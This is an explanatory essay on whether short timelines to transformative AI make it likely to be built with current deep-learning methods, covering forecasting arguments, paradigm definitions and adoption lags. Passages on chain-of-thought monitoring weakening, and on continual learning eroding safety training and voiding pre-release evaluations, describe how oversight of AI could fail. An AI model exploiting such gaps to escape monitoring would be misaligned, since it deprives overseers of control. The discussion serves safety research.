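# Short timelines to transformative AI as evidence that it will be built by current methods

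## The argument and where it came from

If artificial intelligence transforms the world within a few years, developers will probably have built it with methods close to today's, because a different method would not be ready in time. A change of method is much more likely if the transformation takes decades. Researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing serious harm from advanced AI, have used this link between timing and method since about 2016 to decide what to study.

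1. A new way of building AI needs time. Someone has to find it, developers have to scale it up until it beats the strongest existing systems, and the leading companies have to adopt it.
2. If transformative AI arrives within a few years, little of that time is left.
3. So early arrival makes it likely that developers will have used methods close to today's.
4. Late arrival leaves room for one or more changes of method, so it makes the survival of today's methods less certain.

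These premises do not bear on whether transformative AI will arrive early. It could also arrive late without a change of method, since today's methods might improve slowly for decades until they suffice. The argument assumes that humans set the pace of research, but automated AI research, in which AI systems do most or all of the work of improving AI, could change that.

Safety research may be wasted if it applies only to methods that aren't used to build transformative AI. But if current methods turn out to be enough, researchers who wait for new ones may do their work too late.

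### Basic terms

The term "transformative AI" comes from Holden Karnofsky's writing for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016) defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. One of his examples was AI that could analyse the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments to test them, and so speed up science about as much as the Scientific Revolution did. He added that a system would qualify if it could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology of that importance, or if it could perform, at similar cost, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016. The term is looser than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a machine able to do any intellectual task a human can. A system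 might transform the world while lacking many human abilities. Several early authors wrote about AGI instead, but the argument works the same way for both.

A person's "timelines" are a probability distribution over the date transformative AI arrives. Karnofsky's 2016 estimate of at least a 10% chance within 20 years is one point on such a distribution. "Short" timelines here mean arrival within about five years. In 2016 "soon" more often meant fifteen or twenty years. The argument is harder to make for that longer period, because it leaves far more time for a new method to emerge.

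Today's leading systems are neural networks, which are layers of simple connected units. A training procedure adjusts the strength of the connections when the network makes mistakes, so nobody has to write the rules by hand. A large language model is a very large neural network that learns mainly from text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most state-of-the-art general-purpose models share one design, the transformer, which has a mechanism for picking out the most relevant parts of its input.

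In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the network learns broad patterns of language and fact. They then refine it, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Human raters can judge the outputs, or automatic checks can do so in mathematics and programming. Developers also train models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and connect them to tools such as web browsers. "Compute" is the computing power all of this uses. For years most progress came from larger pretraining runs. Since January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, more of it has come from the later stages of training and from extra compute at the time of use.

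"Current methods" means training large neural networks on human data and then by reinforcement learning, running them with long reasoning and tools, and improving them with more compute and better algorithms. "Continuity" means that developers reach transformative AI with these methods, including ordinary improvements to them. A "break" is a change of method large enough that much research on today's systems no longer applies. The "coupling" is the statistical link between arrival date and method: the earlier transformative AI arrives, the more likely continuity is.

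### Three claims that need separating

People who rely on the coupling often run three claims together:

- Early arrival is evidence for continuity.
- Continuity is evidence for early arrival.
- Safety research should therefore study today's systems.

The two claims about evidence are more closely related than they look. If learning one fact raises the probability of another, then learning the other raises the probability of the first, and by the same factor. With E for early arrival and C for continuity,

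P(C | E) / P(C) = P(E | C) / P(E).

In an invented example of 100 equally likely futures, transformative AI arrives early in 30 and late in 70. It comes from current methods in 27 of the early futures and 35 of the late ones, which is 62% of all futures but 90% of the early ones. The probability of early arrival is 30% overall, and about 44% (27 out of 62) if the AI comes from current methods. Early arrival and current methods each raise the probability of the other by a factor of about 1.45.

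That does not justify concluding that current methods will produce transformative AI soon from the claim that they will produce it at all. In the example, 35 of the 62 continuity futures are late. Current methods might suffice only after decades of growth in computing power. Whether they need that long depends on the methods themselves and can't be determined from the time needed to replace them.

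The symmetry also holds only for the bare facts, and people learn about methods through events that give them other information too. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, a 2019 interview, the interviewer asked Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to suppose that AI resembling current systems would turn out not to be the route to AGI. Christiano expected such information to shift his timelines a lot, but he had no strong view about the direction and said the effect would depend on what exactly he had learned. This is reasonable, because news that current methods had stalled would point to a later date, while news that somebody had found a better method could point to an earlier one.

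The claim about research also assumes that current-method research, meaning safety research whose results depend on features of today's systems, can make progress and that its results will carry over to the systems that matter. Someone could accept the coupling and still doubt this. In the same interview, Christiano said that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of smarter-than-human AI, thought it was probably impossible to make AI of the current kind safe. If that is right, continuity is bad news, and the sensible response might be to persuade developers to hold back. The claim can also stand without the coupling, because today's systems are the ones researchers can experiment on. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), justifies its focus on current methods partly by pragmatism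 and partly by the claim that they are the most plausible route to highly capable AI.

### Origins

The argument that short timelines make current methods more likely to produce transformative AI entered the debate as a reply to an objection. Karnofsky had given significant weight to the worry that the important approaches would change so much before transformative AI existed that technical safety work done in 2016 would almost certainly prove irrelevant. In his 2016 essay *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he gave two reasons for having moved away from this worry. He now saw a real chance of transformative AI within 20 years, in which case the worry counted for much less. Conversations with researchers had also convinced him that plenty of technical work was worth doing whatever the date. Only the first reason relies on the link between short timelines and current methods,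 and Karnofsky used it modestly, to weaken an objection in one high-stakes scenario.

MIRI reached the same position from a different starting point. Its earlier research was method-independent, meant to hold however advanced AI is built. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* concentrated on problems that "almost any sufficiently advanced AI system" would face. In May 2016, MIRI (2016) announced that half of its team, three people, would spend most of their time on the narrower case in which techniques similar in character to the machine learning of the day succeed in creating AGI. MIRI gave as its reason the recent progress of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. The announcement included no forecast of when AGI would arrive.

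*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) set out the resulting programme of eight problems for systems whose algorithms were "qualitatively similar to modern machine learning techniques". One was how to train a classifier to notice when its training examples leave a new case ambiguous, so that it can ask a person. Another was how to get a system to help a human overseer judge its work. The paper's case for the research also rested on what the systems might be like, not on short timelines.

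Jessica Taylor, who led the project, treated the timing of AGI and the method used to build it as separate assumptions in a 2016 conference talk, MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. She assumed that future systems would probably look like more powerful versions of existing ones, and that AGI would probably arrive within a couple of decades. She was not confident of either assumption, and offered a fallback for each. Someone who expected AGI to look mostly unlike machine learning might still study the parts that did resemble it, because they were easier to work on and unlikely to become wholly irrelevant. Someone who expected AGI to take longer might still focus on short timelines because they were more urgent. The research could therefore still be useful if either assumption was wrong, but a good guess about methods would not make the safety problems tractable. Progress on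 the eight problems was slow, which Taylor later attributed mainly to their difficulty.

Christiano made the best-known version of the case in November 2016. He called AGI "prosaic" if developers could build it without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He thought the chance of this was above 10%, largely because learning algorithms with plenty of data and computation had done surprisingly well over the previous thirty years compared with approaches that required an understanding of how to think. He guessed that even in 1990, a forecaster forced to describe concretely how AGI might work could have put 10 to 20% on the same family of methods. He made that estimate with hindsight, but if it is roughly right, forecasters can predict methods to some extent even decades ahead.

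Christiano concluded from a chance of that size that prosaic AGI should probably be the largest focus of research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. Researchers could start at once on a concrete model, and much of their work would probably still apply if the eventual systems were different. He added that research done now matters more if powerful AI comes soon (he guessed perhaps ten times more if it came within 15 years), which is also when prosaic AGI is most likely. His conclusion required only that prosaic AGI be plausible and that it would be bad to be unprepared for it.

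He also put a limit on how much it would help to know the right design in advance. Even if every possible design needed its own safety solution, knowing the right one would speed up the work by a factor of at most one divided by the probability of the most likely design. If that design had a one-in-four chance, the factor would be at most four, so not knowing would be a real handicap but no reason to give up. The limit is much less reassuring if the right design is probably one nobody has thought of, since researchers cannot start work on it. In the 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Christiano accepted that his own solution might be "totally useless" if developers did not use learning to build AI. But he expected many of the subproblems to recur, even for expert systems, an older kind of program that applies explicit rules.

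MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) is the clearest early statement of the link between short timelines and current methods. MIRI's researchers had on average become moderately more confident that AGI would arrive before 2035, although they still gave a medium-to-high probability to its arriving later. They reasoned that shorter timelines made AGI more likely to share features with existing machine learning, and MIRI changed its research priorities accordingly. Shorter timelines also left less time for important new organisations to appear, so relations with the leading groups of the day mattered more.

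This change of view was based partly on AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had beaten top human players at the board game Go. MIRI saw that existing techniques had met surprisingly few obstacles on a hard task, so it lowered its estimate of how many conceptual breakthroughs were still needed. Evidence about current methods had therefore shortened its timelines, which in turn raised its estimate of the chance that those methods would be used to build transformative AI. Each step is reasonable on its own, but anyone who also counts AlphaGo as direct evidence for current methods risks counting it twice.

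In 2022 Karnofsky built the link between short timelines and current methods into a procedure he called "nearcasting", which means answering strategic questions about transformative AI on the assumption that it arrives in a world much like the present one, for instance soon and by the methods that AI companies already focus on. His main scenario followed an imaginary company that expected to have such a system within about a year. New network designs might have replaced the transformer by then, but models would still gain their abilities by trial and error in training. He chose this scenario because it was easy to picture in detail, and because the assumption is most likely to hold if transformative AI comes especially soon, which is also when there is the least time to react. He did not present it as his best forecast. He expected any such exercise to look silly in some respects later, and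 suggested repeating it as the world changed.

Ten years after the essays of 2016, the strongest systems are still trained neural networks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes the company's most capable model at the time as a large language model.

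## Decide what counts as the same paradigm

Suppose transformative AI arrives in 2030 as a large neural network that keeps learning after its release and reasons in a form people can't read. It would belong to the current paradigm if that means large-scale machine learning, but not if it means the language models of 2026. Two people could agree on every fact about the system and still disagree about whether the paradigm had changed, so anyone estimating the chance of continuity has to settle the definition first.

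The definition of "same paradigm" alone can move the probability that transformative AI will be built by current methods from near certainty to about 50%. In an example with invented numbers, a forecaster is 97% sure that if transformative AI arrives within five years, it will have learned its abilities from large amounts of data and compute. The same forecaster gives each of four specific features of today's models an 85% chance of surviving in that case. If the definition requires all four features, and they survive or disappear independently, the probability is 0.85⁴, or about 52%. It is 85% if the features all survive or disappear together, and 40% if no two of them ever disappear in the same future.

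### Three widths

Google DeepMind's safety plan of April 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, defines the current paradigm very broadly, as techniques that build on three ideas: scaling up computation and data, using learning and search to turn them into abilities, and finding algorithms that use them more efficiently. This covers language models, the tools and software that turn them into agents, and systems such as AlphaGo, which combined deep reinforcement learning with a search through possible moves. DeepMind gives two examples that would fall outside the paradigm: systems that make minimal use of learning, and human minds copied into computers. It offers six claims in support of expecting the paradigm to last, including the paradigm's head start in investment and expertise, but a definition this broad makes continuity likely even without that evidence.

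DeepMind concluded from the definition that if future systems learn and search, developers will need an accurate signal of whether an action is good or bad, even when the system is more capable than the people overseeing it. This is why it works on "amplified oversight", which uses AI systems to help people judge what AI systems do. The same reasoning would apply to a descendant of AlphaGo as well as to a language model.

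Other parts of the plan depend on narrower assumptions. The plan covers abilities that general-purpose models acquire through gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a network's weights (the strengths of its connections) to reduce its error. DeepMind did not expect AI systems to edit their own weights. It also deferred work on the risk that a model's goals drift as it forms new concepts during use. DeepMind acknowledged that many of its plans would no longer be appropriate after a paradigm shift, but by its definition, some of these narrower assumptions could fail without one.

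Deep learning is a narrower choice, but it still leaves open how the networks are designed, what they learn from and whether they use language. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, places it on a family tree of methods. Neural networks date from the 1950s and the multilayer perceptron, an early layered network, from 1967. Modern deep learning followed around 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots refined with human feedback in 2022 and long written reasoning in 2024. On this tree, today's chatbots share a recent common ancestor with one another and only a distant one with most other neural networks. Alexander asks which common ancestor a future AGI will share with today's chatbots.

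The tree helps to sort out disagreements about whether AI needs a "new paradigm". Alexander places two well-known sceptics of language models on it. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, thinks the first AGIs may come from deep learning but not from language models. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, expects them to combine insights from deep learning with something else. If LeCun is right, deep learning continues and the language-model branch ends. If Marcus is right, even the continuity of deep learning is only partial, although the result could still fit DeepMind's definition. Alexander himself thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning, which he considers a reasonable way to imitate the brain's learning on a computer. The comparison with the brain is better evidence for networks than for any particular way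 of training them. (He also uses the dates on the tree to estimate how long the next paradigm will take to appear.)

Classifying AI systems by descent has a weakness for safety researchers, because descendants need not resemble their ancestors. Reasoning in readable words could disappear in a direct descendant of today's chatbots and appear in a system from a distant branch. Branches of AI also merge much more easily than species do. For example, today's reasoning models combine language modelling with reinforcement learning, which has a long separate history.

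The narrow definition therefore lists a system's features rather than its ancestry. It describes a language model that is pretrained on human text, reasons in words people can read, and has fixed weights after training. "Current methods", as used here, is broader than this definition but narrower than deep learning. These methods include training on human data but don't require readable reasoning or fixed weights.

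### Likely or informative

A broad definition of the paradigm makes continuity likely but tells a researcher little about what to study. People who bet in 2016 on the machine learning of their day have been right so far by DeepMind's definition, but the bet gave them no reason to study reasoning written out in words, which became a standard part of frontier models only around 2024. Knowing only that transformative AI will involve large-scale learning doesn't tell a researcher whether to study language models, game-playing agents or robots.

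Under a broad definition, short timelines also add very little to the probability of continuity, because it is already high. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, news of early arrival can multiply the prior probability of continuity, P(C), by at most 1/P(C). If P(C) is 97%, that limit is about 1.03.

A narrow definition of the paradigm is much more informative to a researcher, but transformative AI could fall outside it even on short timelines. Lack of time is a reason to doubt only changes that need years of invention, scaling and adoption. Some features of today's models could disappear in an ordinary update. A developer can add a new kind of memory to an existing model, or reward it differently in training, without waiting for a rival to deep learning to mature. Early arrival is therefore most informative about features that would take years to replace but might well disappear over several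 decades.

### Features that safety research relies on

The table separates four features that the phrase "current paradigm" usually bundles together.

| Feature | Research that depends on it | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training by gradient descent | Methods that shape behaviour through the training signal | Still the main method, with some additions that do without it |
| Learning from human text | Methods that assume a model's concepts resemble people's, such as training on written principles | Still the starting point, but later training also uses the model's own outputs |
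| Readable reasoning | Monitoring what a model writes as it works through a problem | Weakening |
| Fixed weights | Safety tests before release, and approvals based on them | Still normal in deployed models, but many researchers are working to change it |

Gradient descent looks the least likely of the four to be replaced. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang et al., 2026) surveys ways of updating a model without gradient descent. For example, developers can merge the weights of several models, or improve the instructions a model receives without changing its weights. These methods mostly modify models that gradient descent has already produced, so they add to it more than they replace it.

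The role of human text is changing more. In much of today's reinforcement learning, developers train a model on its own answers. Hou and colleagues report that this tends to erase less of the model's earlier ability than training on data from elsewhere, which gives developers another reason to do it. The model still starts from human language, but we can't tell from the training method how far its concepts have since moved away from human ones.

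Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, saw a safety opportunity in systems that "think" in human language, because overseers can check the written reasoning for an intent to misbehave. They warned that this opportunity might be fragile and urged developers to consider how their design decisions would affect it. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in the UK AI Security Institute's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that allow frontier systems to be monitored were weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

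### Fixed weights and continual learning

Continual learning is the ability to keep gaining knowledge and skill without losing what one already has. People do this all their lives, but deployed language models mostly don't. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes their usual life cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. A chatbot can recall information about a user without continual learning. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that Claude stores information from chats in a separate database and looks it up when needed. In late October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described deployed models as "largely static".

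A lot of safety work depends on a model's weights staying fixed after release. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) identifies lost certification, rather than computing time, as the main drawback of learning after release. A released model has benchmark results, a review by testers who try to make it misbehave, and increasingly an outside sign-off, all for one exact set of weights. The paper proposes a way for a model to update its weights in sequence without changing the released file. This might simplify the paperwork, but a model that has learned something will behave differently, so the old test results may no longer describe it.

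Learning after release could also undo safety training. *Are we in a continual learning overhang*, an early 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a model that refuses a certain kind of request. If further learning changes what the model classes as deception or harm, it may frame the same request differently and comply. Training done before release provides some evidence for the general worry. Hou and colleagues cite a benchmark called TRACE, on which training a model on a series of new tasks eroded its safety behaviour as well as its general ability. They also cite work in which part of such a loss was recoverable because the underlying knowledge was still there.

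Developers can make a system learn without changing its weights. They can give it notes that carry over between sessions, a library of skills that it writes and reuses, or working rules that it revises after feedback. This is already common, and it shows that "fixed weights" is an imperfect name for what safety testing needs. A test before release covers the model and the notes and skills it had at the time. If these grow, the system's behaviour can change even though its weights don't.

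Researchers don't yet know how far this can go without changes to the weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared methods in settings where new subjects appear, facts go out of date or an agent's experience builds up. Compressing a model's context made it more efficient but did little to help it learn new tasks. Reinforcement learning during use was best at taking in changed facts, but it was sensitive to errors in the reward. The paper concludes that some kinds of change require new weights and others require only better external support.

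Changing the weights works, but not yet reliably. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained models from the Qwen3 family on twenty facts, one after another. A model could easily recite a new fact but had more trouble using it, and later training overwrote earlier behaviour. Sometimes a trace of the lost fact remained in the probabilities the model gave to possible answers. *Learning, Fast and Slow*, a 2026 conference paper, reduced this overwriting with a method that quickly captures the details of a task in text that the model reads, while changing the weights slowly. The method needed as few as a third of the training examples that reinforcement learning alone required. It also kept the model closer to its original behaviour, and the model then learned the next task more easily.

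A more ambitious line of work at Google builds learning into the network. In Titans, a design from the end of 2024, a memory component adjusts its own weights slightly whenever the input is surprising. Its successor, Hope, has blocks that update at different speeds, so that the fast ones take in new material and the slow ones preserve lasting information. In one experiment, models had to learn two rare languages, Manchu and then Kalamang. Ordinary models lost the first when they learned the second, while a version with memory that updates at three speeds kept almost all of it. These tests were small by frontier standards. According to *Are we in a continual learning overhang*, the largest Titans model had 760 million parameters (adjustable weights), and the largest model built entirely on the Hope design had 1.3 billion. The experiments also included a modified 8-billion-parameter model.

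*Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) continues this work with a separate "sleep" phase, in which the model consolidates recent memories into longer-lasting ones. Its tests again include learning new categories and new languages in sequence. Cost is another obstacle to using any of these designs widely. Companies now serve many users at once from one set of weights, and they would lose much of that efficiency if each user's copy learned separately. According to the LessWrong post, early uses will therefore probably be updates shared by many customers, or custom models for firms willing to pay for them.

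If a frontier developer adopted such a method, the result would still be deep learning, and DeepMind's definition would count it as the same paradigm because the method is an algorithmic innovation in learning. The narrow definition would count it as a new paradigm, and much of the work on testing models before release would need rethinking. The change could happen on short timelines, because the new components can be added to existing models and several groups are already testing them.

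### Choosing a definition

Researchers should define the paradigm by the features their own work needs. Someone who monitors a model's written reasoning needs future systems to keep reasoning in readable text, but their weights can change after release if the monitor keeps running. Someone who designs tests for new models needs the system to stay roughly as it was when tested, whether or not its reasoning is readable. For research on supervising systems more capable than their overseers, it may be enough that developers still train AI with some signal of good and bad behaviour. Researchers in these three areas could share one forecast of AI progress and still give very different probabilities that the paradigm will continue, each correct for its purpose.

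The researcher then has to apply the same definition to the historical record. If the arrival of the transformer counts as a past paradigm change, its replacement must count as a future one, even if the new system is still a neural network.

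## Estimate how long a new method takes to reach the frontier

The time a new method takes to reach the frontier is the time until someone discovers it plus the adoption lag, which is the time from its first demonstration to its use in the strongest systems. If discovery takes three more years and adoption another two, the new method reaches the frontier around the end of 2031. The two need separate estimates because discovery depends on ideas and how many people are looking for them, while adoption depends more on hardware, money and whether companies have any reason to change.

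### How long adoption took in the past

Backpropagation is the usual example of a long wait. It calculates how much each connection in a neural network contributed to an error, so that gradient descent can correct it. According to *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), Linnainmaa described its efficient form in 1970 without mentioning neural networks, and Werbos published the first version for them in 1981. In 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams made it popular with experiments showing that a network could use it to form useful internal representations. Hinton recalled in an interview quoted in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) that machine-learning researchers later "really lost interest in backpropagation".

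The method reached the top of the field in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition network. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* introduced the network, which had 60 million parameters and learned to sort images into 1,000 categories from 1.3 million examples. For 81% of the test images, the right category was among its five best guesses, which was considerably better than any earlier result. The network ran on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally meant for drawing images on a screen. AlexNet came 26 years after the 1986 paper and 42 years after Linnainmaa's.

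Computing power was most of what had been missing. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) reports that in 2010 plain backpropagation, by then decades old, set a record in reading handwritten digits when run on a GPU. Researchers also had to learn how to train networks with many layers, where the error signal tends to fade or explode as it passes back through them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites an experiment in which Andrej Karpathy cut the error rate of a 1989 digit-reading network by 60% by rebuilding it with later algorithmic improvements.

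The transformer reached the frontier much faster. Vaswani and colleagues introduced it in 2017 for machine translation, where it immediately beat the best existing systems. OpenAI released GPT-3, a very large transformer language model, in 2020, and ChatGPT in 2022.

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers took about two years to reach the frontier. In 2022, Zelikman and colleagues showed a simple version, which trained a model on those of its own explanations that had led to correct answers. Benjamin Todd writes in 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (updated October 2026) that early attempts did not get far because each step of reasoning was so unreliable that long chains went wrong, and a model that almost never reaches the right answer has almost nothing to learn from. By 2024 the underlying models were good enough, and OpenAI's o1 scored 70% on a set of graduate-level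 science questions on which GPT-4 had done little better than guessing the year before.

The lag for mixture of experts depends almost entirely on where one starts counting. Such a network contains many specialised parts and uses only a few of them for each input, so developers can enlarge it without a proportional increase in the computation each input requires. Jacobs, Jordan, Nowlan and Hinton proposed the idea in 1991, Shazeer and colleagues built it into very large language networks in 2017, and Google used it in Gemini 1.5 in 2024.

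| Method | First demonstration | Use in the strongest systems | Lag | What it was waiting for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1986 (procedure: 1970) | AlexNet, 2012 | 26 years (42 from 1970) | Faster chips, large sets of labelled data, ways to train deep networks |
| Mixture of experts | 1991 (at large scale: 2017) | Gemini 1.5, 2024 | 33 years (7 from 2017) | Models so large that running all of the network became too expensive |
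| Transformer | 2017 | GPT-3, 2020; ChatGPT, 2022 | 3 to 5 years | Larger training runs |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable problems | 2022 | o1, 2024 | 2 years | Language models that got some answers right |

Methods took a long time to reach the frontier when they needed chips, data or models that did not exist yet. The lag was short when developers could apply the method to something they had already built. Much more of what a new method would need exists in 2026 than existed for backpropagation in 1986, so two to five years is a better estimate than several decades.

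But the table includes only methods that succeeded. Most proposals never reach the frontier, and one that eventually does can look like a failure for a long time. In 1995 nobody could have known that backpropagation was 17 years away from AlexNet. The table therefore roughly indicates how fast a method can reach the frontier, but not how likely any particular proposal is to do so.

### A rule for the time to discovery

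To estimate when the next big discovery will come, Scott Alexander uses Lindy's Law in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. This is the expectation that something will last about as long again as it has lasted already. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed the formula behind it. If a method has lasted T years, the chance that a successor replaces it within t more years is

P = t / (T + t).

The formula follows from the assumption that the present is a random moment in the method's life. The method ends within t years only if more than T/(T + t) of its life is already over, and the chance of that is 1 − T/(T + t) = t/(T + t). Gott first used this reasoning in 1969 when he visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He gave it a 50% chance of lasting between about 2.7 and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later.

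Alexander applies the rule to transformers, which were nine years old in 2026. It gives an even chance of a comparable advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. He dates deep learning to 2010, which made it sixteen years old, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an advance on that scale within a little more than five years. He was answering people who dismiss the risks of AI because they think language models can never become AGI. He argues that even if AGI needs an advance as large as the transformer or deep learning, they should expect a 25% chance of one within three to five years. For the same reason, short timelines make it less likely that transformative AI will need a new method, but they don't rule it out.

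The rule may overstate the chance of a break, because an advance as important as the transformer could build on it instead of replacing it. For example, developers added human feedback and long written reasoning to the transformer. If, say, only half of such advances replace what came before, the chance of a break within three years is about 13% rather than 25%.

Base rates from 80,000 Hours can be used as a check. Todd counts a new driver of progress, such as reasoning models, every one or two years, and a more fundamental advance, such as the transformer or deep learning itself, about every ten years. If fundamental advances arrive at random once every ten years on average, the chance of at least one in four years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. Alexander's rule gives 4/13, or 31%, for transformers over the same period. The agreement is only weak confirmation, because both figures rest on the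 same two or three events.

Todd expects at least one new driver of AI progress by 2030. He thinks new drivers appear regularly because researchers notice when one source of progress is running out and look for another. Most past drivers would count as ordinary improvements to current methods. But he says one weakness researchers are now working on is that models can't continually update their weights. For anyone whose safety tests assume fixed weights, a solution to that would be a break from current methods, even if it arrived as routinely as the earlier drivers did.

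### Adding the adoption lag

Alexander's rule estimates only the wait for a discovery. If adoption takes two years, a method must appear within the next two years to be in use four years from now. For transformers, this lowers the chance of such a method from 4/13 (31%) to 2/11 (18%). A one-year lag gives 3/12 (25%). If the lag is five years, as it was between the transformer and ChatGPT, a method discovered after today can't be in use within four years.

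This calculation assumes that the successor does not exist yet, but nobody can know that. We can observe only that no successor has reached the frontier. If adoption takes two years, a method from 2025 would not be there yet even if it will eventually succeed. We can then be confident only that no successor was discovered in the seven years from 2017 to 2024, and one could be in use by 2030 if it is discovered between 2024 and 2028. The chance of that is 4/(7 + 4), or 36%. An adoption lag therefore makes a break less likely only if we are confident that none of the methods already published will succeed. Published candidates include Google's Titans and Hope, which build learning into the network.

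Alexander argues that the lag will be much shorter next time. He says that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and "we've already scaled up". If someone invents a new paradigm in 2030, any leading company willing to bet on it could quickly train a model the size of a human brain.

The growth of computing power supports him. DeepMind cites an estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, it grows about a thousandfold in five years. In 2017, researchers whose method needed a thousand times more compute had to wait for companies to buy the chips. Today companies could in principle go from a small experiment to a very large training run without waiting.

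Recent experience with reinforcement learning also supports him. According to 80,000 Hours, it grew from a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 to more than half by October 2026. OpenAI announced o3 only three months after its predecessor, o1. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reproduced many of o1's results with R1, a model whose reinforcement learning used only about $1 million worth of computing. But reinforcement learning improved the same kind of model on the same kind of chip, so its quick adoption is weak evidence about how long a method that replaced the model would take.

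DeepMind expects a new method to have a harder time because companies have planned their data centres around the current paradigm, and a new one would be hard to run on them as efficiently. How much this matters depends on the method. GPUs suit neural networks because both graphics and neural networks need huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Today's chips would also suit a new method that worked this way, but not one that depended on long sequences of steps, each needing the result of the one before.

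Small experiments can also be misleading. DeepMind notes that transformers overtook convolutional networks in computer vision only when researchers pretrained them on far more images than the million or so in ImageNet. A company that compared the two on ImageNet alone would have kept the older design. So a company may have to spend heavily on a new method before learning whether it is better, and failed attempts at that scale take months even if the company already has the chips.

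Alexander's reply therefore works well for methods that fit existing chips and software, where a lag of about a year seems plausible. For less compatible methods, it is safer to assume the two to five years seen in recent cases.

### Whether companies would want to switch

DeepMind supports its expectation that the current paradigm will last with six claims:

1. Increases in compute, data and algorithmic efficiency have driven the long-run progress of AI.
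2. These inputs can plausibly keep growing at their historical rates for about five years.
3. Further growth in them will continue to make AI systems meaningfully more capable.
4. The current paradigm has a large head start over any new rival in expertise and investment.
5. As long as it keeps delivering progress, companies have less incentive to invest in alternatives.
6. There is little evidence of a mature alternative that is nearly as promising.

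Claims 1 to 3 answer the objection that progress will stall, and claims 4 to 6 answer the objection that another method will replace current ones.

As evidence of current methods' head start, DeepMind cites an estimate that the cost of training frontier systems rose 2.4-fold a year between 2016 and 2024. Nvidia, the largest supplier of the chips, had grown about thirtyfold in five years. The head start also includes people trained in these methods. Coursera, an online teaching company, counted 6.8 million enrolments in its AI courses in 2023, and people who learn today's methods are best placed to contribute ideas to them.

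DeepMind says companies would hesitate to fund alternatives because the research is riskier, it takes longer to pay off, and a change of paradigm could make their existing investments worthless. Alexander agrees that leading companies won't risk pursuing a new paradigm while larger language models keep getting better.

The lack of a mature rival is better evidence about the adoption of new methods than about their discovery. In April 2025 DeepMind knew of no alternative, not even an immature one, that came close to competing with current methods. A method about to take over would probably have been visible by then, but one at an early stage might look as unpromising as neural networks did around 2000. DeepMind concedes that its argument is not decisive, because paradigm shifts have been common in science and nobody can survey all of AI research.

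DeepMind also raises an objection to its own view about incentives. If frontier AI needs exponentially more compute, it also needs exponentially more money, so a cheaper method becomes more valuable every year. If costs grow 2.4-fold a year, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $8 billion in five years. DeepMind still expects the vast majority of research money to stay with the current paradigm. Even if that is right, it may do little to keep the paradigm from being replaced, because a small share of such budgets can pay for a lot of exploratory research.

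All of this applies to the current paradigm under DeepMind's broad definition. The head start and the weak incentives are much smaller obstacles for a new network design or a new way of storing memories, because the same engineers could build either one in the same data centres. Someone who defines the paradigm narrowly therefore can't rely on claims 4 to 6 to the same extent.

If companies stay with the old method until it stops improving, when they switch to a new one depends on how long the old one keeps improving. Alexander expects "a few months of confusion" while the companies try out proposals they already have, after which one of them works and progress resumes at its old rate from where it stopped. In that case, extrapolating the progress of language models could give the right date for AGI even if AGI is not a language model.

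Events in 2024 fit this account in part. While many observers were saying that progress had stalled, reinforcement learning on checkable problems took over as a source of improvement. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the software and research tasks that models can complete by how long human experts need for them. According to 80,000 Hours, that length doubled every seven months before 2024 and has doubled every four months since. But developers kept the transformer throughout, so the episode shows only that the source of improvement can change smoothly while the method stays the same. Neural networks in the 1990s are a less encouraging precedent, since the interruption lasted many years. The field is far larger now and has many more proposals to try, which makes such a long interruption less likely.

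In Alexander's scenario, the trend would give safety researchers no warning of a change in method. Much of their work on language models could become irrelevant within months, while forecasts of the arrival date stayed the same. The possibility of such a change also makes a smooth trend towards an early date weaker evidence for continuity than it looks.

### Whether the rule suits research

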